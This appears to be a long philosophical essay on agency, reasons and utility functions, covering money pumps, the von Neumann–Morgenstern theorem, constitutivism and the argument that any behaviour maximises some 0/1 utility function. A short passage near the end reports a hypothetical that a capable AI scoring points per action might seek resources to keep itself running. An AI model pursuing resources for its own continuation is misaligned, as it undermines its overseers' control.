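# Does every system have a reason to become an agent, and does every system already maximise some utility function?

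## The two questions and the terms they need

In philosophy and decision theory, an agent is a system that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People and animals are the standard examples. Decision theorists usually describe an agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. On this account, a rational agent picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

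That description raises two questions. The first is whether a system with no goals has any reason to acquire some, or would do so unprompted. The second is whether describing a system as maximising a utility function rules anything out. The definition doesn't limit which numbers go with which outcomes, and with enough freedom in choosing them, one can find a utility function that fits any behaviour.

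### Four cases

Take a rock on a hillside, a thermostat, a human heart and a chess program. Which of them are goal-directed, in the rough sense of acting so that certain outcomes come about across a range of circumstances? (The exact definition is in dispute.)

A rock rolls downhill when pushed, but it has no preference for the valley, and it is hard to see what reason it could have to form one. Yet a physicist could still describe the rock, at least until it stops in a ditch, as maximising the negative of its height, because every metre of rolling lowers it.

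The thermostat is the classic disputed case. *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, a philosophical text on when it is appropriate to explain things by beliefs and desires, considers a thermostat that keeps a room close to 68 degrees. Its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. This rule explains everything the supposed goal explained, and the text concludes that the goal account is false. One might add that this thermostat does not maximise closeness to 68 very well, since it lets the room drift two degrees either way. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) appeals to intuition instead, saying that most people would not call a thermostat a true agent because it only reacts and has no internal way to evaluate alternatives.

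A heart has a function, and evolution explains how it came to have one, but that doesn't mean the heart wants anything. Nor does it maximise the blood it pumps, since it pumps far more during a sprint than during sleep. If it maximises anything, it must be something like its owner's survival, and then it is unclear why the goal should belong to the heart rather than the owner. It is more natural to say that the chess program has a goal, since many such programs score positions and choose the move that leads to the best one. But if anyone had a reason for the program to have a goal, it was the programmers.

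Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sorted such cases by how an observer can best predict them. From the physical stance, the observer uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes the thing will do what it is designed to do, as most people do with an alarm clock and as Dennett would have us do with a heart. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively has beliefs in the fullest sense. He extended this stance to chess computers and, more modestly, to thermostats.

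Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, build instead on an older definition with four conditions. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The rock has a boundary but seems to fail the second condition, since something else set it rolling. The thermostat arguably meets all four. Abel and colleagues argue that these verdicts are not facts about the system alone, because each condition depends on a choice the observer makes, such as where to draw the boundary or, most important here, which goals to count as meaningful.

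### Histories, policies and utilities

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) models a system as something that receives an observation and returns an action at each time step. A history is the sequence of observations and actions up to some moment or over the system's whole lifetime. A policy is a rule that gives the system's action for every history it could face, or a probability for each action if the system behaves randomly.

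The thermostat shows why a policy has to depend on histories and not just the latest observation. At 68 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room last reached 66 or 70. A policy also covers histories that never happen. Two thermostats in a mild climate could behave identically for twenty years and still have different policies, because one of them would have failed at the first hard frost. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when the best description of it is a policy, stated directly as a rule from inputs to outputs, and a goal adds nothing.

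An outcome is whatever the utility function assigns a number to. It can be as simple as the room's temperature at noon or as detailed as the complete history of the room and every click of the switch. Orseau and colleagues let utility depend on the entire history so far, including the system's own actions. This matters because a utility function over whole histories can reward a system for having done exactly what it did.

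When the outcome of an action is uncertain, decision theorists work with expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an action A,

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and being dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. An expected utility maximiser takes the umbrella.

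If the three numbers are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which beats 4, so the advice is now to leave it. The choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their ranking. It does not depend on the zero point or the unit, so doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, leaves every choice the same.

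### The pizza money pump

The usual argument that people's preferences should fit such numbers begins with a person whose preferences do not. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay widely read among people who work on AI safety, describes a diner who prefers onion to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function represents these preferences, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple than mushroom, and mushroom than onion.

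Suppose the diner is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza. She can swap it for pineapple for one cent, and she pays because she prefers pineapple. Before she takes a bite, someone offers to swap the pineapple for onion for free, and she accepts. They then offer to swap the onion for mushroom, also for free, and she accepts again. She now has the slice she started with and one cent less. A hundred rounds of these trades would cost her a dollar.

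Philosophers call this a money pump. The diner has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy (here, refusing every trade) would have left her strictly better off. She ends up worse off by her own standards, even though she was glad to make each trade. Her taste in toppings is not at fault, because any of the six strict orderings of the three toppings would have prevented the loss. An argument that goes from preferences no utility function represents to a loss by the holder's own standards is called a coherence argument.

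The pump works only if the diner is willing to trade whenever she prefers what is on offer, and only if she cares about the cent. The essay concedes that she must care about money, and suggests that a reader who doubts she does think of the cent as time wasted on moving slices around. But even then, she must want to do something else with the time.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Ruling out circles gets us only as far as a ranking. The step from a ranking to expected utility comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives its four axioms, which in words are these:

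1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other, or finds them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
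4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this remains so after one mixes each of them, in the same proportions, with any third lottery C.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The encyclopedia's holiday example shows where the numbers come from. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then find the lottery between those two cities that the traveller considers exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The utilities summarise which exchanges the traveller would accept.

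Real people break these axioms. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery on a hundred tickets in which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the option that could pay $2,500. The switch violates independence, because the 66 tickets pay the same in both options before and after the change. So the theorem excludes these preferences if an outcome is just an amount of money. But the conflict can disappear if "nothing, after turning down a sure $2,400" counts as a different outcome from plain "nothing". How much the theorem excludes therefore depends on how finely we distinguish outcomes.

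The theorem shows only that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, some utility function describes them. It does not show that the agent consults that function or that anything inside the agent computes utilities. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he funds every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, with no options in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 per life and a price of $590,000 equally well, though he may never have thought of a price and may find the idea offensive.

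*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports a stronger objection from several philosophers, that a person can be representable by a utility function without having one. The same person can also be described as having different degrees of belief and not maximising expected utility, so anyone who favours the expected-utility description needs a reason for choosing it.

The theorem also does not show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, or ought to. Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that, but *There are no coherence theorems* points out that they depend on assumptions that could be false, whereas the theorem needs no substantive assumptions.

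### Where the questions meet

We would naturally say that the rock wants nothing, so it has no reason to change. It won't trade anything for pizza, and if someone takes a cent from it, it loses nothing it cared about. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), primary author Katja Grace likewise limits coherence arguments to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

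But an observer can always assign the rock wants that fit what it does. Abel and colleagues suggest the goal of rolling down a hill or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Dennett made a similar point about the lectern he was speaking from. A rational agent that believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world, and wanted above all to remain there, would stay put, as the lectern does. An observer can do the same for any system by assigning utility 1 to whatever it in fact does and 0 to everything else. Grace accepts this too, and notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

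Dennett replied that attributing desires to the lectern gives us no predictive power, because we already knew it would do nothing and chose the desires to match. His objection seems right, but it concerns whether the description is useful and leaves open whether it is false.

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "preference". Some economists take a preference to be just a choice, or a disposition to choose. On that reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* notes, preferences are automatically complete if the agent must choose one way or another. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, which explains the choice but is not the same thing as the choice.

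The argument gives the rock no reason to become anything else, whether preferences are patterns in behaviour or judgements. If they are only patterns in behaviour, we can say the rock has some, but a utility function already fits them, so the rock has nothing to correct. If they are judgements, the rock has none, so it can't be money-pumped. On the behavioural reading, if outcomes can be whole histories, the diner makes no mistake either, because we can always say she prefers exactly that sequence of swaps, including paying the cent. To show that she makes a mistake, we need a notion of wanting strict enough that she could fail to get what she wants, and under a notion that strict the rock wants nothing. That leaves the systems in between, especially those with what Grace calls weak goals, meaning some drive towards something, at least sometimes. These systems may want enough to end up worse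 off by their own standards.

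## Whether a thing without goals can have a reason to acquire them

A company could dig up a block of quartz, refine it into silicon and make chips from it, one of which might run a chess program. The heat of the furnace would be one cause of this change, and the company would have a reason to bring it about, because it wants to sell chips. But neither fact gives the quartz itself a reason to become a chip.

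A "reason" can be an explanation of why something happened or a consideration in favour of doing something. A cracked bolt can be the reason a bridge fell, but only in the first sense. A person can have a reason of the second kind that never affects what they do, as when a smoker has good reason to quit but keeps smoking. Causes can also change what someone wants without giving them any reason to want it, as when a head injury changes a person's temper. Evolution has caused there to be animals that pursue things, but that doesn't mean anything ever had a reason to become one.

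There is a simple argument that a rock has no such reason:

1. A thing has a reason to change only if the change would serve something it cares about.
2. A rock cares about nothing.
3. So a rock has no reason to change, and in particular no reason to become an agent.

By the same argument, a rock has no reason to remain a rock. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

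### Reasons and motives

In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of something like the first premise. He distinguished two ways to understand the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if the action would serve some motive the person has. On the external reading, it can be true whatever the person's motives are. Williams counted many things as motives, including loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and concern for other people.

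For Williams, whether a person has a reason to do something depends, roughly, on whether they could get from their existing motives to the action by deliberating soundly. Wanting to do it is not enough. A man who wants a gin and tonic, and believes the petrol he is holding is gin, thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he is wrong. People can also have reasons they don't know about, because they are ignorant of some relevant fact. Williams understood deliberation broadly, to include working out how to fit two aims into one day, and imagining an outcome vividly enough to start or stop wanting it. So a person can acquire new motives by deliberating, but has to have some to begin with.

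Williams argues against external reasons using the example of Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams asks whether the family tradition could still be a reason for him to enlist.

Williams argued that if something is a reason for acting, people must sometimes be able to act for that reason. The family's tradition can't by itself explain Owen's enlisting, since their claim is supposed to hold even while he has no motive to enlist. He would first have to believe that the tradition is a reason. If his family's speeches swept him into that belief, they would only have caused it. Someone who believes in external reasons needs Owen to reach the belief by deliberating correctly. But he has no motive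 to deliberate from, and if he had one, the reason would have been internal all along. Williams concluded that claims about external reasons are false or incoherent, or else a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted.

Many philosophers reject this conclusion, partly because Williams's view implies that a cruel man has no reason to stop if nothing he cares about would lead him to stop. Williams was willing to call such a man cruel, but thought it was bluff to call him irrational as well.

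Even if Williams was wrong about the cruel man, it doesn't follow that the rock has reasons. On Williams's reconstruction, an external reason would still move the agent if the agent deliberated rationally, and rocks can't deliberate. One could drop the reference to deliberation and say that a reason is a fact that counts in favour of something. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, lists this among the things we take to be true of reasons, but adds that the fact has to count in favour of something for someone. Perhaps the world would be better if the rock became part of a happy creature. Anyone who could bring that about would then have a reason to, and it is hard to see what we would add by saying that the rock has the reason too. So the argument can use a weaker first premise than Williams's, that only things that can respond to reasons have them.

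Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made a related point in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). According to a summary that MinibearRex (2012) reposted, even the most persuasive program won't run on a rock. An argument can affect a mind only if some rules of inference or action already operate in that mind. Lewis Carroll illustrated this for logic in 1895 with a tortoise that accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true then so is the conclusion, but the tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion. More premises don't help, because the tortoise lacks the habit of inferring things from premises. Similarly, telling a rock that it would be good to have goals would have no effect unless the rock already pursued what is good.

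### Why be an agent at all?

Constitutivist philosophers think that certain reasons come simply from being an agent. Christine Korsgaard argues that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, and that this commits anyone who acts to Kant's categorical imperative. David Velleman argues that action aims at intelligibility, so agents try to do what makes sense to them. If either is right, every agent has some reasons whatever else it wants. Could one of these be a reason to become an agent?

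David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) argues that constitutivists can't supply a reason to become an agent. The argument starts from a comparison with chess, which Silverstein's "The Shmagency Question" (2015) spells out. The aim of checkmate determines which moves are correct for anyone playing. But if the building is about to collapse, a player may have no reason to advance her rook, even if that is the correct move. The standards of chess matter to her only if she has a reason to play, and the rules of chess don't provide one.

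Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", a being that is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. It listens to the constitutivist's case and asks why it should be an agent. The constitutivist has shown only that if it has a reason to be an agent, it has a reason to do certain other things. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), Enoch adds that norms built into agency may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have, and that they can matter only if we have an independent reason to be agents.

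Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. Agency covers far more, since someone who gives up chess and takes up the violin is acting as an agent throughout. It is also "closed" under reflection. A player can stop playing chess while she considers whether to play, but considering whether to be an agent involves weighing reasons, which is something agents do. So anyone who seriously asks Enoch's question is already an agent. Ferrero accepts that people can leave agency, for good by suicide or for a night with a sleeping pill, but holds that they are still agents while they decide whether to leave.

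This reply doesn't extend to a rock, because it depends on someone asking the question. Ferrero grants that there can be things completely indifferent to agency, and argues only that they pose no challenge to constitutivism. If such a thing happened to make sounds exactly like the shmagent's speech, the sounds would have no more significance than a trained parrot's recitation. So Ferrero may have shown that we can't step outside agency and demand a reason to return, but this doesn't give something that isn't an agent a reason to become one.

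It also doesn't prove that the rock has no reason, since we can ask the question on the rock's behalf. Enoch objects similarly to Ferrero's reply. He says the sceptic need not be an actual person, because the sceptic stands for a problem that we face.

On Silverstein's view, nothing that isn't an agent can have a reason to become one. Reasons for action bear on what to do, and a thing that can't act has nothing to do. In a passage that Leffler quotes, Silverstein writes that "only agents can be in the market for reasons for action". He points out, however, that agents often have reasons to suspend or end their agency, for example to take a nap or to jump on a grenade to save their comrades. A sleeper in a burning house does have a reason to wake up, but only because she still wants to live while she is asleep.

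Ferrero notes that children become full agents gradually, through a process that includes browbeating, manipulation and simple kinds of argument. For much of that time, the reasons for the change are mainly the parents'. The child acquires its own reasons as it comes to want things, so its development doesn't show that a thing without goals can have a reason to acquire them.

Leffler's objection to Silverstein is more serious. Leffler grants Korsgaard's account of agency and imagines Martians whose behaviour comes from ordinary beliefs and desires, and whose psychology doesn't involve the categorical imperative at all. They aren't agents by Korsgaard's standard, but they are intelligent, weigh facts against each other, and prefer some ways of behaving to others. They certainly seem to have reasons, and a Martian could sensibly wonder whether to become an agent of Korsgaard's kind. Leffler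 concludes that constitutivism can explain only some reasons.

I think the example works against Silverstein if agency is as demanding as Korsgaard says.

The Martian example doesn't show that a rock has a reason to become an agent, because a Martian can have such a reason only if it already cares about something that the change would serve. Without its desires and its ability to weigh facts, it no longer seems to have any reasons. The simple argument depends on whether a thing cares about anything, and a strict theory of agency can be wrong about that.

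### Hearts, reflexes and plants

The second premise, that a rock cares about nothing, looks safe. Many living things don't think either, yet they have functions and can malfunction, and some things are good or bad for them. If any of that is enough for having reasons, then a thing can have reasons without caring about anything.

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, so pumping is their function. But this definition is too broad. The philosopher Mark Bedau described a stick that floats down a stream and gets pinned against a rock by the backwash it creates. The stick stays there because it creates the backwash, and the backwash results from its being there, but creating backwash is surely not the stick's function.

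Ruth Millikan's 1984 account avoids this by bringing in ancestry. Roughly, a heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that helps explain why organisms went on producing hearts. Neither the stick nor a rock has such ancestors. The account also makes sense of malfunction. A heart that only quivers still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts pumped.

A function gives us a standard for judging the heart, but it doesn't give the heart a reason to meet that standard. Enoch's point about chess applies here too. A part can also perform its function against its owner's interests. When a honeybee stings a mammal, the barbed sting does what it evolved to do, and she dies because it tears out of her body. Someone putting in eye drops has a reason to keep her eye open, but her blink reflex closes it anyway. The reflex has a function, though it would be strange to say that it has a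 reason that competes with hers.

Plants are a harder case, because water is good for a tomato plant as a whole and frost is bad for it. Williams considered whether needs like this give people reasons. He concluded that a person has no internal reason to pursue what he needs if he truly has no interest in it and neither correcting his beliefs nor deliberating from his motives would change that. Williams thought we resist saying this about a man who refuses his medicine because we suspect that, at some level, he must want to be well. We don't suspect that a tomato plant wants to be well.

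Someone who rejects Williams's view could argue that needs provide reasons by themselves. Then the tomato might have a reason to acquire goals, since a plant that could look for water would survive more droughts. This seems to me the best case against the simple argument, but it is about plants and doesn't show that every system has such a reason.

 Nothing is good or bad for a rock. If it splits, there are two rocks, and neither is worse off.

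Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationales" for reasons that explain what an organism does even though nobody ever had them in mind. In this sense a young sunflower has a reason to turn towards the sun. It has this reason because turning towards the sun helped earlier sunflowers to reproduce, so it can't have the same kind of reason to acquire goals if no earlier sunflower had any.

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, writing in the online magazine Edge, holds that even a bacterium swimming towards glucose acts on its own behalf. He suggests, though he says he isn't sure, that a system does so if it can replicate and can carry out a thermodynamic work cycle. A system carries out such a cycle when, like an engine, it uses energy to do work and returns to a state from which it can do so again. This criterion rules out rocks and thermostats, but also chess programs, which don't replicate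 themselves, and mules, unless the replication of their cells counts.

Others find ends in physics itself. In Rod Swenson's theory, even the rolling currents in a heated layer of fluid have an end, which is to produce entropy as fast as conditions allow. If that were right, a rock rolling downhill might have an end too. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami object in *Making mind matter with irruption theory* that a living thing that used up its available energy as fast as possible would soon die. They also argue that if an organism's end is just a universal physical tendency, the end plays no part of its own in producing behaviour.

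Froese and colleagues propose that measurement should in principle be able to distinguish behaviour directed at an end from behaviour that isn't. That seems fair, but they also require that the difference not rest on processes that already have a sufficient physical explanation, which asks too much. Electronics fully explains how a chess program scores a position, and the score still affects the move. They speculate that an organism's ends show up as extra unpredictability in its bodily processes. Unless something like that is true, their test would deny ends to people as well as to chess programs.

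### What counts as choosing

To settle all these cases by saying that only things that can choose have reasons, we would need an account of choosing that excludes rocks and thermostats without also excluding every machine. It is unclear what that account would be. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out a difficulty with relying on choice in this way. If we define a machine's preferences by asking which of two histories it would choose given plenty of time to think, we could apply the same definition to a rock.

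If choosing just means producing different outputs for different inputs, the thermostat chooses. Ferrero's definition of full agency requires the ability to ask for reasons and give them, which excludes the thermostat but also chess programs, dogs and babies. A more promising idea is that a chooser represents several options, predicts the outcome of each and takes the one it ranks highest. Many chess programs do this, but rocks and ordinary thermostats don't.

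But suppose someone adds a small processor to the thermostat. It predicts the temperature of the room an hour from now with the heating on and with it off, and picks the option that it predicts will bring the room closer to 68 degrees. The thermostat now passes the test. Either it has begun to care a little about the temperature, or choosing in this sense isn't enough for having reasons, in which case the chess program also needs something more to have them.

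## How any behaviour is made optimal by a utility of ones and zeros

Unlike the thermostat with an added processor, which compares two predictions and picks the better one, the ordinary thermostat predicts nothing. It still perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does and 0 to anything else. The same construction works just as well for rocks and people. Several writers have described it in slightly different ways, and the differences matter because one version gives the wrong answer for a system that can stop early.

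### Dewey's proof

Dewey (2011) gave an early statement of the claim that every possible agent maximises some utility function, in *Learning What to Value*, a paper about machines far more intelligent than people. Dewey thought that machines built to maximise reward would often work against human goals, and compared them with machines that maximise a utility function over everything they observe and do. He argued that reward maximisers share a characteristic way of behaving, but utility maximisers do not, because every possible agent is one. The proof is in a draft that Welch and Tyler (2011) were discussing in an internet newsgroup by April 2011. A later version seems to have left it out.

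Let A be the agent's policy, and suppose for now that it is deterministic, so it returns exactly one action for each history. Dewey's utility function assigns a whole history utility 1 if every action in it is the one A returns for the history up to that point, and 0 otherwise.

No history scores more than 1. A system that follows A scores 1 whatever it observes, so its expected utility is 1 regardless of how likely each observation is. Suppose another system departs from A in a situation that arises with probability q. It scores 0 whenever that situation arises, so its expected utility is at most 1 − q. Following A is therefore optimal, and any departure with nonzero probability lowers expected utility.

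The thermostat from earlier switches the heating on at 66 degrees, switches it off at 70, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the readings are 66, 68 and 70, then "on, on, off" scores 1 on Dewey's function. If the boiler is broken and the readings are 66, 60 and 52, then "on, on, on" also scores 1, although the room is getting colder. A better thermostat, which held the room within a tenth of a degree of 68, would score 0 as soon as it switched off below 70. So the ordinary thermostat maximises Dewey's function perfectly even though it is mediocre at keeping the room close to 68, because the function gives no weight to warmth.

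Under Dewey's function, once a history contains a mismatch, its utility is 0 whatever happens next. Suppose someone jams the thermostat's switch for one reading, so that the heating stays off at 66. Every later action is then equally good, even though the thermostat's policy still specifies what to do. The function makes the thermostat's behaviour optimal, but it doesn't distinguish the thermostat from another device that would behave differently after a fault.

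### Scoring each step separately

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used a version that scores one action at a time:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A system's total is the sum of its scores on all its steps. Over ten steps, a system that follows the policy gets 10, and one that departs from it once gets 9. No system can get a higher total than one that follows the policy, because no step can score more than 1 and following the policy scores 1 on every step, whatever the world does in response. Shah assumed that each action has a known outcome when explaining the result, but the argument doesn't need that assumption.

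Scoring by steps also deals with the jammed switch, because after the fault the system can still earn points by going back to the policy. But if a system runs forever, its total is infinite whether it makes no mistakes or ten. The usual remedy is to discount later steps. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, a system that never departs from the policy has a total of 10. A mistake on the first step lowers that total by 1, and a mistake on the second lowers it by 0.9.

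Shah noted that the construction had appeared before, for example in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda on training machines with reward functions learned from people's feedback. Leike and colleagues wanted to show that a suitable reward function exists in principle. They let H be the set of all histories in which the machine behaves acceptably, and reward the machine every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H. Any policy optimal for this reward keeps the machine's behaviour within H. They added that a real reward model might be unable to represent such a function, or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

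This version is more general, since H can include many different ways of behaving. But it needs a slightly stronger condition than Leike and colleagues gave, since they required only that H not be empty. If H contained only histories in which a coin lands heads, no policy could guarantee staying in it. If H contains every history in which the system follows a particular policy, the system can always stay in H by following that policy. The reward then has the same effect as Dewey's function.

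### When stopping early scores less

A co-author of that agenda commented on Shah's post that rewarding a system for having an acceptable history is different from rewarding it for each action that matches the policy. In the second case, the system might depart from the policy once to collect more points later.

Suppose a machine runs for at most four steps and can either stop or beep at each one. Stopping ends the run. Its policy is to stop at the first step and to beep at any later step it reaches. The machine therefore stops immediately and scores 1. If it had beeped at the first step, it would have scored 0 for that step, but it could then have scored 1 on each of the three remaining steps by following its policy and beeping.

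| Behaviour | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total by steps | Whole-history utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 1 | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Beeps four times | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The machine's actual behaviour is therefore not optimal under the step-by-step function. Discounting later steps makes it optimal only if the discount is steep. If each step counts for half as much as the one before, the three later beeps are worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875, and stopping scores higher. If each counts for 0.6 times as much, they are worth 1.176, and beeping scores higher.

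The commenter fixed this by giving the machine 0 on every step after it first departs from the policy. With this change, beeping four times scores 0 in total and stopping scores 1. Shah accepted the point and said he had been assuming that runs never end, in which case either version works.

The repair brings back the problem of the jammed switch, since nothing after a mistake affects the score. Scoring 0 for following the policy and −1 for each departure is simpler and avoids both problems. Stopping at once then scores 0, and beeping four times scores −1. From any point onwards, a system can score at most 0, and it does so only by following the policy from there. This also works for endless runs, without discounting.

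Subtracting 1 from every step makes a difference because it takes 4 from a four-step history and only 1 from a history that ends after one step. Subtracting the same amount from every history would change nothing, since the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary.

The same issue came up over one of Shah's examples, a robot that constantly twitches. Shah had in mind a random number generator connected to some motors, which plans nothing. Another commenter suggested that a twitching robot might be dangerous, because it can't twitch if it's broken, so it might seek control of resources to keep itself working. That would be a reasonable worry about a capable planner that scored a point for every twitch. Shah replied that if his robot breaks down on Tuesday, the utility function it was maximising must have given 1 to its breaking down on Tuesday.

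### Policies that randomise

The proofs so far assume that the policy gives a single action for each history, so they don't cover the random number generator. Suppose that at every step the robot twitches left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and never stays still, although it could. It is then unclear which actions should score 1.

We could give 1 to both twitches and 0 to staying still. The robot then scores 1 on every step, so its behaviour is optimal, but a robot that always twitched left would do equally well. If we instead score each action by its probability, with 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right, the robot's random behaviour is no longer optimal. It averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 per step, while a robot that always twitched left would get 0.7.

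If outcomes are histories, a randomising policy can tie for best, but no choice of utilities can make it better than every deterministic policy. Its expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the deterministic policies it mixes, and an average can't exceed the largest of them.

To make the random policy the unique best one, we have to change what the utility function applies to. We could count the random number as something the robot observes. Its rule is then "twitch left if the number is below 0.7, and right otherwise", which is deterministic, so the original proofs apply. Or we could let utility depend on the policy itself, assigning 1 only to a robot whose probabilities are exactly 0.7 and 0.3. But then two robots could make the same twitches all their lives and have different utilities.

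Shah also gives the example of an agent that follows a policy in which the action for every possible history was generated at random. The 0/1 utility applies to this agent as it does to the thermostat, because the agent just follows the listed actions, however arbitrary they are.

### The constant utility

An even easier way to find a utility function that a system maximises is to give every history the same number. Whatever the system does is then optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell encountered this problem in 2000, when they were working out how to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, so they needed another way to choose among reward functions. One of their suggestions was to prefer those under which departing from the observed behaviour would lose a lot of reward.

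A constant utility function even satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries has preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

A constant utility function is enough to show that everything maximises some utility function. Using ones and zeros also makes a system's behaviour strictly better than any alternative, at least when the behaviour isn't random. Given the thermostat's step-by-step utility function, we could work out its whole policy by checking which action scores 1 after each history. We couldn't work out any system's policy from a constant function.

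### Tyler and Kennaway on whether this is a utility function at all

In 2011 and 2012 Tim Tyler, who had taken part in the newsgroup discussion, defended Dewey's result on a web forum where people were complaining about talk of human "utility functions". He held that any computable agent, meaning one whose behaviour a computer could in principle reproduce, has a utility function. If people are computable, they have utility functions too.

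One critic proposed as a counterexample an agent whose choices between pairs of options go in a circle, like the pizza diner's. Tyler replied that a utility function can depend on what the agent has observed and remembers as well as on what it picks. Otherwise it couldn't represent an ordinary preference, such as wanting a jam sandwich because you have just eaten a peanut butter one.

The counterexample fails if utility can depend on both the offer and the choice. Three toppings make three possible pairs, so there are six combinations of an offer and a choice. We can assign a utility of 1 to the three combinations the agent produces and 0 to the other three. The critic anticipated this and objected that it simply writes the agent's decision procedure into the utility function.

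Richard Kennaway pressed that objection most forcefully. He called Dewey's construction the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. He argued that the agent doesn't use such a function to choose, and that an observer can't use it to predict anything because nobody can calculate it until the agent has acted.

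Tyler answered that one can use this utility function to build a working model of the agent. The model lists the available actions, calculates what the agent would do, gives that action 1 and the others 0, and takes the action with the highest score. In the same environment, the model does the same things as the agent. Kennaway replied that the model contains a copy of the agent. The copy picks the action, and the model then labels that action 1 and performs it, so the labelling contributes nothing. Tyler didn't see why the copy mattered. He argued that the model is a utility maximiser because it assigns utilities to its options and takes the best one. He added that without the labelling there would be no proof.

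Tyler seems right about what Dewey proved. Dewey claimed that a utility maximiser can reproduce any agent's behaviour, and a maximiser with a copy of the agent inside is still a maximiser. But Kennaway is right about how the model works, because its behaviour stays exactly the same if we remove the scores and let the copy act directly. By contrast, a chess program that searches for the position with the highest score could not pick a move without the scores.

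Kennaway also made a weaker, technical objection. He said that a function with no values between 0 and 1 can't be a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because their utilities apply to lotteries and must fill an interval. But the outcomes themselves can all have utility 0 or 1. A lottery with a 30 per cent chance of a history that scores 1 has an expected utility of 0.3, and ranking lotteries in this way satisfies all four axioms. Kennaway replied that people can hold lotteries in the real world, where every actual result would score 0 or 1. That is true, but it is also true of a lottery whose only prizes are a car and nothing, and such a lottery still has an expected utility before the draw.

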